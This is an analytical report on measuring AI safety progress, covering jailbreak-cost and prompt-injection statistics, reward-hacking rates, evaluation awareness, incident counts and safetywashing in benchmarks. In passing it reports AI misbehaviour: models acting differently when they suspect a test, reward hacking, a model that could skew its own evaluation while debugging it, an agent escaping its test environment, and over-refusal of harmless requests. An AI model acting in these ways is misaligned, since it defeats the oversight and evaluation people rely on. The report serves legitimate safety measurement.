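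More realistic tests should make evaluation awareness less of a problem, and Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts. It admits that its measures of awareness are imperfect, so it can't be sure how much the realism helps. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that gave models internet access. The pause made testing safer but left the company with less evidence about how its models behave online.

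Automated tests can cover long conversations cheaply. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and adapt to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Grading the results is difficult. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that AI graders can overlook harmful information, favour long answers and prefer models from their own developer. In a separate benchmark of how well AI can judge proposals for safety research, a model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about how well AI grades conversations, but it isn't encouraging.

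Automation also gives models some influence over their own tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company did not think this posed a significant risk for that model, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to distort the results.

The evidence for longer access is weaker. Charnock and colleagues argue plausibly that testers would find more with additional time, but they don't estimate how many more dangerous capabilities testers find in 20 days than in five. They also point out that a developer may change its model during a long testing period and release a different version from the one tested.

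More testing time won't help much if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that checking models for misalignment was "starting to get really hard" and would require new techniques. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him in an article on one candidate, *interpretability*, which examines a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. Google DeepMind has released interpretability tools, partly to look for differences between the reasoning a model reports and what happens inside it.

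## Measuring whether mitigations get stronger

Once inability arguments fail, an analyst needs to know whether mitigations are getting harder to defeat. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate safety benchmark under normal conditions, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it, so ratings from ordinary use don't settle the question.

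Researchers can measure the time or money an expert needs to defeat a safeguard, or how often the safeguard fails within a fixed number of attempts. They can also count the harms people report once models are in use.

### The cost of getting through

UK AISI measures how long its expert testers, posing as attackers, take to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024–2025, on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took an expert 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

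AISI credits this kind of progress to added layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known weaknesses. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours. But the testers broke through the safeguards both times, as they have with every system AISI has tested. The answers their jailbreaks extract are about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. So the stronger safeguard delayed the attacker without making the eventual answers much less useful.

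The hours of effort needed to get past a safeguard don't measure how dangerous the model would be without it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a model may comply with a request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use. This is one reason to want results from both before and after mitigation.

FAR.AI estimates the cost in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2026 across five threat domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber). They ran 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random from known techniques and 500 that experts guided. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

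| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a successful attack, not the amount FAR.AI spent. A thousand failed attacks can't rule out a success rate of one in several hundred, so the bound is roughly what the search would cost at the highest success rate that is plausible given those failures. The true cost could be much higher, and there may be no successful attack for this kind of search to find.

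How weak a model looks also depends on who is attacking it. Random attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ratio of 3.5. With expert guidance, the rates were 77% and 46%, a ratio of 1.7. The models' estimated attack costs in dollars differed by a factor of 4.8, presumably because the estimate also depends on the cost of each attempt and on a correction for attacks that largely duplicate one another. Timm and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the cost, which changed the amounts but not the ranking of the models.

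The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, explains that the amounts assume an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools and measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. These are often more powerful and might defeat all four models for less money.

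### Failures in a fixed number of attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica, one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks tests resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system processes. Gray Swan reports that an attacker compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

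The choice of 15 matters a great deal. If every attack has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is:

F = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On that assumption, a single attack would succeed about 0.16% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 17% of the time against Nemotron. The published rates differ by a factor of 41, but the rates per attack differ by a factor of about 110. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would compromise Argon 79% of the time.

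The 79% is only an illustration, because real attacks aren't independent. Many exploit the same weakness, and some tasks may resist all of them. But a low failure rate after 15 attempts doesn't show that a model will withstand persistent attackers. Before it launched the tracker, Gray Swan ran a public competition on the same kind of attack. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 21,000 per model, and that no model "came out clean".

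The tracker also measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This is a propensity test because no attacker is involved, so an analyst shouldn't average these results with those on prompt injection. The results also come from only 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 runs would be 4%, so to get a rate of 0.8%, Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times. Repeated runs of one scenario are weaker evidence than the same number of runs on different scenarios.

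Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, which gives Nvidia some influence over how Gray Swan tests Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia's own model still had the worst published result on prompt injection, so the partnership evidently didn't prevent an unfavorable finding.

### Forty times against 1.7 times

AISI's report makes it tempting to compare safeguards directly with capabilities. It estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles about every eight months. Over six months, that is growth by a factor of:

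2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7

Over the same length of time, the effort needed to defeat a biological safeguard grew 40-fold, so mitigations would appear to have improved about 24 times as much as capabilities. AISI's later estimate that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months raises the capability factor only to 2.4, so the newer data barely change the comparison.

The 40-fold increase comes from only one pair of systems. AISI doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or two companies had different ones all along. AISI found elsewhere that two recent models from different providers required very different amounts of expert time on the same kind of request. If the better-protected system had come out first, the same two tests would have shown a 40-fold decline.

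The 40-fold increase is weak evidence of a trend. Two more 40-fold increases would raise the seven hours to 11,200 hours within a year, which is more than five years of full-time work. In July 2026, after AISI's tests, FAR.AI found that a random search could defeat two leading models for less than $300 each.

There is also no strong reason to expect safeguards to improve steadily. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It concluded that safeguard strength depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put in. A developer can cut that investment from one release to the next.

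The two factors also concern different risks. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended domains, and AISI often found safeguards against other harmful requests much easier to bypass, even on the same model. A fair comparison would use growth in hacking ability and tests of safeguards against hacking requests. FAR.AI has one such test result, which shows no improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 had at least roughly as many universal jailbreaks for cyber threats.

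Even with matching risks, hours of attack and hours of human work are different units. Of 100 people who want help with a weapon, perhaps 80 would give up within an hour, 10 more would give up before seven hours, and 10 would keep going. If all of them had an expert's skill and would try for at least ten minutes, the weaker ten-minute safeguard would stop nobody and the stronger seven-hour one would stop 90. The number who got through would fall by a factor of 10, even though the attack takes about 40 times as long. With a more patient group, the number might hardly fall at all, and one persistent attacker could also share a working jailbreak with the others.

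### The weakest model within reach

Attackers can choose a weaker model than the one AISI found hardest to defeat. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole system depends heavily on the least protected capable models people can access. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98–100% of the time in every domain tested.

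This suggests a different statistic. For a given dangerous skill, an analyst could list every available model that has it and record the effort needed to defeat the easiest one:

E(t) = the smallest effort among models that are available at time t and have the skill

Suppose two models have the skill, and their safeguards take 10 minutes and seven hours to defeat, respectively. If the second developer strengthens its safeguards so that they take 70 hours to defeat, the average effort increases about tenfold, but E stays at 10 minutes. E rises only when the first developer improves its safeguards or withdraws its model.

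Open-weight models make E even harder to raise. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into these models and can switch off their other safeguards. Developers can't recall released copies, so once someone releases an open-weight model with the skill, E is likely to stay low permanently.

Strong safeguards on the best models can still be useful, because a weaker model matters only if it is capable of causing the harm in question. According to external data that AISI cites, open models are between four and eight months behind closed ones. Good safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay widespread access to a new dangerous skill, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". An analyst could measure it directly as the time between the first model with a given skill and the first model that has the skill and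 whose safeguards are easy to defeat.

### From snapshots to a trend

FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's tracker each show large differences between models at about one time, but neither shows whether models in general are becoming harder to defeat. Combining them doesn't show this either, because they measure protection against different threats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in July and its Gemini 4 Argon did very well in December, but the July result is about users who want help with weapons or hacking, and the December result is about outsiders who hijack an AI system while it works for someone else. The two results therefore don't show whether Google improved its protection against either threat.

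FAR.AI's closest approach to a repeated test was running the same attacks on successive versions of a model. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number of universal jailbreaks or more, and random search found more on it overall, so a report covering only biology would have overstated the progress.

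The leaderboard can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI made progress, because testing also found no universal jailbreaks in their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The older and newer models both get the best possible result, so the test is saturated and needs stronger attacks to distinguish them.

A useful series of tests would have to keep constant the attackers' skill, time and budget, the harmful requests, the share of those requests that an attack must unlock, and the format of the conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco, tested closed models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two formats. If testers switch formats between editions, a model can move up or down the ranking without any change in its safeguards.

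They also need to keep the same rule for what counts as a failure. A common academic method was to check whether a response opened by agreeing to help. That no longer works because OpenAI now trains models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. The old rule would count some of these harmless answers as failures. FAR.AI instead checks whether the model actually complied, whether the answer serves the attacker's goal, and how many points it covers on a list written for that goal.

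The series should also include unnecessary refusals, which Anthropic recommends measuring. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues) paired each harmful request with a harmless version. On scales of 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 for risk and 22 for refusing harmless requests, while OpenAI's o1 scored 22 for risk and 5 for refusals. A developer whose model went from o1's scores to Claude's would reduce its risk score by about a third but more than quadruple its unnecessary refusals.

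Developers fix the weaknesses that testers report, and FAR.AI gave the affected companies full transcripts of its successful attacks. Repeating the same attacks next year would therefore partly measure whether the companies fixed those weaknesses. But if FAR.AI replaced every attack, it couldn't tell whether a change in results came from the safeguards or the new attacks.

Testers can avoid this problem by running the old attacks and a new, unpublished set on both the old and new models. The results on the new set show whether the protection extends beyond known attacks. Ideally, they would run all the tests in the same week, because a company can change the filters around an existing model without renaming the model. They should also report the number of attempts alongside any dollar cost, since cheaper access to a model makes it cheaper to search for a working attack even if the safeguards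 are as good as before.

### Harm recorded in use

Mitigations exist to prevent harm, so measuring the harm itself would be better still. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. RockCyber cites a 56.4% increase from 2023 to 2024, so the count has been growing quickly, but its growth has not clearly sped up.

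A rising count doesn't mean that mitigations are getting weaker. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. The number of incidents in it is roughly the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported and accepted

If use doubled in 2025 and reporting stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% even though the count rose by 55%. Growing press attention could also raise the count. A 20% increase in use and a 30% increase in the share of harm that reached the database would together account for the whole rise, with no change in harm per use. Nobody has measured use or reporting well enough to choose between these explanations.

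The collection method also has a large effect on incident counts. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable but slower to appear, and skews them towards English-language media and prominent cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

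The totals also change after publication. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI notes that new entries can change the figures for earlier years. Editors have had an extra year to find incidents from 2024, so the growth for 2025 could turn out higher. If they added 40 incidents to the 2025 total and none to the 2024 total, the increase would be 73%. As with late safety results, an analyst should allow the same amount of time for each year's incidents to be added.

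Surveys avoid some of these problems because they report a share of a known group. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but the proportion of those affected that had three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These organisations may have had worse safeguards, used AI more, or become better at noticing incidents.

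Neither source provides much evidence about the safeguards that AISI and FAR.AI test. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of the reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images, and finds that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation has risen every year since 2021. A company could make its biological safeguards 40 times harder to defeat without preventing any fake celebrity videos. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that an analyst would expect a year without one whether or not the safeguards worked.

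In 2026, developers disclosed cases in which their agents had acted without authorisation, including one in which an experimental model escaped its test environment. These disclosures add evidence of harm or near-harm that no outside attacker caused, but they are too few and too dependent on what companies choose to reveal to show a trend.

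## Separating safety progress from capability progress

A model's score on a safety test can rise even if its developer has done nothing to make it safer. Suppose a company gives two of its models a multiple-choice test about everyday ethics, and the newer one scores 15 points higher. The company may have trained it to behave better, or the newer model may just be better at multiple-choice tests. In the second case the test measures capability, and an analyst who counts it as safety evidence is counting capability on both sides of the capability-to-safety ratio.

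If the analyst counts published results, a developer could fill the safety section of its system card with tests like this one and make the ratio look better than it should. The distortion is worse if S is built from the scores, because capability growth would then raise both S and C. The ratio could stay level for years even if nobody did any safety work.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. The practice isn't necessarily dishonest, since people may think of ordinary capability work as safety research because a safety team did it. Ren and colleagues looked for benchmarks that make safetywashing easy by checking how closely models' safety scores followed their general capability.

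### Comparing safety scores with capability

The method has four steps:

1. Ren and colleagues put models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, into a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They analysed 27 *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, separately from 26 *chat models*, which developers had trained further to follow instructions.
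2. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a benchmark with scores from 10 to 90 would count for much more than one with scores from 60 to 70.
3. They combined the columns into one capability score using the *first principal component*. This is the set of weights, of a fixed overall size, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
4. They arranged each safety benchmark's scores so that higher meant safer, then calculated the *rank correlation* between those scores and the capability score.

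A teacher could use a principal component to combine 12 exam marks into one. Physics would get a large weight if pupils who do well in it tend to do well in most other subjects. Drawing would get a small weight if marks in it are unrelated to marks in the rest. Applied to benchmark results, the same method produced a score that accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. One number is therefore a fair summary of these models' general ability, though it misses more than a quarter of the variation among the chat models.

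A rank correlation compares only how the models rank on capability and how they rank on safety. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues used two yardsticks to decide what counts as high. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A safety benchmark in that range is no more distinct from capability than one capability test is from another. They treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

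| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two models' answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
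| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to known jailbreak prompts | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The study includes MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because researchers often treat matching human preferences as alignment, a safety goal. People also prefer cleverer answers, so it is unsurprising that more capable models do well on both. Scores on around half of the study's safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability.

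A developer can't improve a WMDP score by making a model more capable, so Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing. But a model that knows more gets a lower score, almost by definition. If an analyst includes average WMDP scores in S, the ratio will worsen whenever capability grows, and the analyst will again be measuring capability twice.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject of the test. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two terms together:

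Brier score = calibration error + average of P(1 − P)

Here P is the model's actual accuracy at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 99% confident and right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, so the first term is zero for both. But the second term is 0.01 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks much better calibrated by Brier score. Dropping the second term fixes this, because both models then score zero.

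### Safety beyond what capability predicts

A correlation describes a benchmark, but an analyst may want to know whether a particular model is safer than its capability would suggest. One way is to fit a line through the scores of several models and see how far each model is from it. The distance is called the *residual*. In this invented example, higher safety scores are better, and the fitted line is:

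predicted safety = 36 + 0.8 × capability

| Model | Capability | Safety score | Predicted safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 48 | 44 | +4 |
| B | 20 | 44 | 52 | −8 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 76 | 68 | +8 |
| E | 50 | 72 | 76 | −4 |

The rank correlation is 80%, about the same as for MT-Bench, because the two rankings differ only in that A and B swap places, as do D and E. But the models' residuals still differ, with D 8 points safer than its capability predicts and E 4 points less safe.

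Suppose C and E are successive models from one company. The company can truthfully announce that its safety score rose by 12 points, but the line predicts a 16-point rise from the growth in capability alone. The safety score therefore rose 4 points less than the trend predicts.

A model's residual depends heavily on which other models are in the sample. If the analyst refits the line without D, E's residual changes from −4 to about +0.6, even though E's own scores are unchanged. A real analysis needs many more than five models and should report how much the residuals change when one model is left out.

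Fitting a new line every year would also hide any progress that all companies made together, because the residuals from a fitted line always average zero. To measure a trend, the analyst has to keep the first year's line. If next year's model F has a capability of 60 and a safety score of 90, the old line predicts 84, so F's residual is +6. This method works only until the line reaches the maximum safety score. If the maximum is 100, the line reaches it at a capability of 80, and models more capable than that cannot score above the line.

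Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep adjusting scores for capability. Researchers studying how well image-recognition models handle corrupted images once proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually returned to metrics that didn't. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer tests that are separate from capability by design, such as calibration error. Their concern is a good reason to use such tests where they exist, but analysts limited to published scores often won't have that choice.

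### Gains that come from capability

E scores 12 points higher than C, so if the test measures something that protects people, E's users are better protected. Its negative residual doesn't make it more dangerous than C. If a model gives fewer dangerous answers about drug doses because it knows more pharmacology, it is still safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve a real safety property, but conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that more capable models won't solve.

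The raw score is therefore the better guide to whether a model is safe enough to use, while the residual better shows whether developers are improving safety more than capability growth alone would have. A capability-to-safety ratio is usually used to measure that additional improvement, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't ignore the raw score.

Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous in ways that better truthfulness scores don't offset. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which a safety assessment may rate as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

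Adjusting for capability can also remove too much. Companies with the most capable models often have the most money for safety work, so a line fitted across companies may attribute some of the effect of that spending to capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) found some support for this concern. In its sample, models with similar scores on knowledge tests had different safety scores depending on their developer. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −14% on one safety measure and 26% on another. These averages are rough because each developer contributed only a few models, but they suggest that a developer's choices matter a great deal to safety scores.

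A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random numbers would have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues offer a more realistic example in R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The benchmark's official score had a 76% correlation with MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 16%. The second metric looks much better by the test for safetywashing, but a model that labeled every record safe would get a perfect score on it and miss every unsafe one. The official score has a similar flaw, because a model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

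### Results on newer models

The chat models in the 2024 study included some with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), as well as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer models have long since surpassed. This range probably makes correlations with capability look stronger than they would among the leading models, which differ much less.

In the closest newer study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models, 26 of them released after October 2024, on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to their rankings on capability tests than to their rankings on other tests of the same kind. The findings held for both older and newer models when the two groups were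 analysed separately.

They also found that refusal tests were an important exception. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests measured something different from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, and models that did better on the first kind tended to do worse on the second. OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals, was clearly unlike any of the capability tests Desai and colleagues compared it with. The two kinds of refusal test are therefore promising candidates for S, as long as the analyst includes both.

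Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test that appears in many developers' reports, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Ren and colleagues had already found a 76.8% correlation with capability for the BBQ questions whose passages do contain the answer, and complained that Google DeepMind was reporting them as a safety metric.

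BBQ accuracy still counts towards some safety scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists it as one of five tests that Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard averages. GPT-5 scored 0.97 on BBQ and Grok 4 scored 0.94, but on HarmBench, which tests compliance with harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. Their overall averages differ by 0.14, but would differ by 0.17 without BBQ. Including a test of reasoning therefore makes Grok 4, the less protected model, look slightly closer to GPT-5 than it is.

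Desai and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about low correlations between safety and capability scores. They found that benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with one another, and that sharing this method predicted agreement better than sharing a subject. Many jailbreak tests use this method, while capability tests often have fixed answers, so some of the apparent separation between safety and capability may come from how the tests are graded.

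Wang and colleagues, who are independent researchers, ranked up to 22 models from 2024–25 on several safety tests and on a combination of MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science). They then compared the residuals, the part of each safety ranking that capability didn't predict. The residuals for AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks, had a 72% correlation with those for a separate jailbreak test. This is decent evidence that residuals can measure something real, because noise alone would be unlikely to produce such a strong correlation. It doesn't show that either test captures safety in general, since both measure compliance with harmful requests.

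AgentHarm has the opposite problem to ETHICS because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest GPQA scores, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main tests. It may have refused the tasks or been too weak to finish them.

Small samples misled these researchers at first. Their first seven models showed a correlation of −64% between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge metrics, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 2% with 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 50% in either direction. The relationship between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios also weakened in a larger sample, from −44% to −16%, though the change was within the margin of error.

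The negative result for weapons knowledge seems likely to persist. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has tracked models from nine companies for more than three years. It reports that the leading models have surpassed human experts on tests relevant to biosecurity and are still improving.

### Capability and risk on separate leaderboards

An analyst can also avoid mixing the two by never combining them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where Ren and several co-authors worked, launched a dashboard in late 2025 with separate leaderboards for text capability, visual capability and risk. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, each capability score is an average of five benchmarks. The Risk Index is an average of six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer:

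- The Virology Capabilities Test's refusal set measures how useful a model is for biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses.
- Agent Red Teaming measures resistance to jailbreaks.
- A calibration test compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on very hard academic questions.
- MASK measures how easily pressure leads a model to give answers it has reason to think are false.
- Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm measure deception and intentional harm in text-based games.

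Ren and colleagues found that Machiavelli, jailbreak resistance and calibration error had low or negative correlations with capability, so at least half of the index uses the kinds of test that capability growth alone is less likely to improve.

The capability and risk leaderboards rank the models quite differently. At launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first on both capability leaderboards and ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a week later, averaged second place on capability and had the best Risk Index, 33.6. In spring 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72* ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on both capability leaderboards and fourth on risk, behind three Anthropic models.

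The Risk Index still averages tests of different risks. GPT-5.5 did worst on refusing virology requests, yet on MASK it beat the models from every other leading company. If all six tests have equal weight, a 20-point worsening in honesty under pressure and a 20-point improvement in virology refusals would leave the index unchanged. For readers concerned with one of these risks, the score on that test alone is more useful than the index.

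Rankings also can't show whether models are becoming safer. Suppose two companies both halve their models' rate of sycophancy in a year, but the more capable model is still more sycophantic. The correlation between capability and safety is as negative as before, even though both models improved.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index recorded so far rose within a year by 31% for hacking and 38% for biological risk. But a running maximum can only rise or stay level, so it wouldn't show a year in which every new model was safer than the last. The median for each year's new models would show both increases and decreases.

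Someone could now repeat the residual calculation on models from late 2026, using the ECI as the capability score and iAfrica's account of Gray Swan's tracker to identify the available safety tests. They would have to either leave out the tracker's measures of excessive token use and ideological bias or justify treating them as safety. They would then need to calculate a separate residual for each remaining test.

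## Combining the measures into a ratio

By this stage an analyst has a capability score, a count of published safety results and some evidence about whether safeguards hold. The table lists four ways to compare capability with safety using these measures.

| Name | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Count ratio | N_C / N_S | Numbers of published capability results and safety results |
| Growth comparison | C₁ − C₀, beside (S₁ − S₀) / S₀ | Capability and safety evidence at the start (0) and end (1) of a period |
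| Threshold coverage | T_E / T | T is the number of capability thresholds a developer's models have crossed, and T_E is the number of those with published evidence that the mitigation works |
| Effort ratio | X_C / X_S | Money, staff, compute or papers devoted to capability and to safety |

The count ratio and the effort ratio rise when safety falls behind, while threshold coverage falls. Inverting threshold coverage would make it rise too, but T / T_E is undefined for a developer that has published no evidence, which is the case readers most need to know about.

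The count ratio is the easiest to calculate, but it is also the easiest to change. In Stanford HAI's tables it was 36 to 5, or 7.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists 21 automated tests of dangerous capabilities: ten in biology, six in cybersecurity and five in AI research. Adding them to the safety side of Stanford HAI's count would lower the ratio to 1.4 (36 to 26), while adding them to the capability side would raise it to 11.4 (57 to 5). How one document's tests are classified can therefore change the ratio by a factor of about eight.

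### Neighbouring quarters, opposite answers

Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores for the detail in developers' reports can serve as S in a growth comparison. The average score was 0.57 in the second quarter of 2023, 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.66 in the third quarter of that year. Over roughly the same period, the best ECI score rose from about 126, for the original GPT-4, to 150, for GPT-5.

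Capability therefore rose by about 24 points, while reporting either halved or rose by 16%, depending on which quarter ends the series. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the record was a little lower at the end of the second quarter, but capability had clearly risen by then.

The two changes have to be shown side by side instead of as a ratio because the ECI has no natural zero, so a percentage increase in it is meaningless. Dividing percentages can mislead even when the capability measure has a natural zero. If capability doubles (100% growth) and reporting grows by 5%, the ratio of the growth rates is 20. If reporting shrinks by 5%, the ratio is −20, although the two situations are almost the same. Dividing growth factors avoids this problem. The ratios are then 2 / 1.05 = 1.9 and 2 / 0.95 = 2.1, and the higher ratio corresponds to the worse case.

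The starting quarter matters as much as the final one. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so an analyst could reasonably start in the first quarter of that year. An analyst could also use only the scores for sensitive content, the subject closest to safety.

| Series | Ending in Q2 2025 | Ending in Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven subjects, from Q2 2023 | −51% | +16% |
| All seven subjects, from Q1 2023 | −66% | −20% |
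| Sensitive content, from Q2 2023 | about +20% | about +200% |
| Sensitive content, from Q1 2023 | −69% | −22% |

Someone who wanted to show that reporting had collapsed, or that it had tripled, could find a suitable row.

Small samples cause most of this instability. The first quarter of 2023 has four models, the second has 11, and the two quarters of 2025 have 22 and 11. If one of the 11 models in the last quarter averaged 2.0, the other ten would average 0.53, and excluding that model would turn the 16% rise into a fall. The privacy average rose from zero to 0.64 in one quarter, but that is only seven points across 11 models, which three well-documented models could supply. The dataset also lists some base models more than once, in different sizes and variants, so 11 models may represent fewer than 11 decisions about what to publish.

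Pooling models by year gives a steadier average, which fell from 0.58 across 38 models in 2023 to 0.42 across 47 models in the first three quarters of 2025, a drop of 28%. This is the best of these figures to compare with the rise in capability, although it still mostly covers social impacts rather than dangerous uses.

Published comparisons often omit this kind of uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review that found only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A growth comparison should at least give the number of models at each end and show how the result changes when the series starts or stops one quarter earlier.

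### Evidence for crossed thresholds

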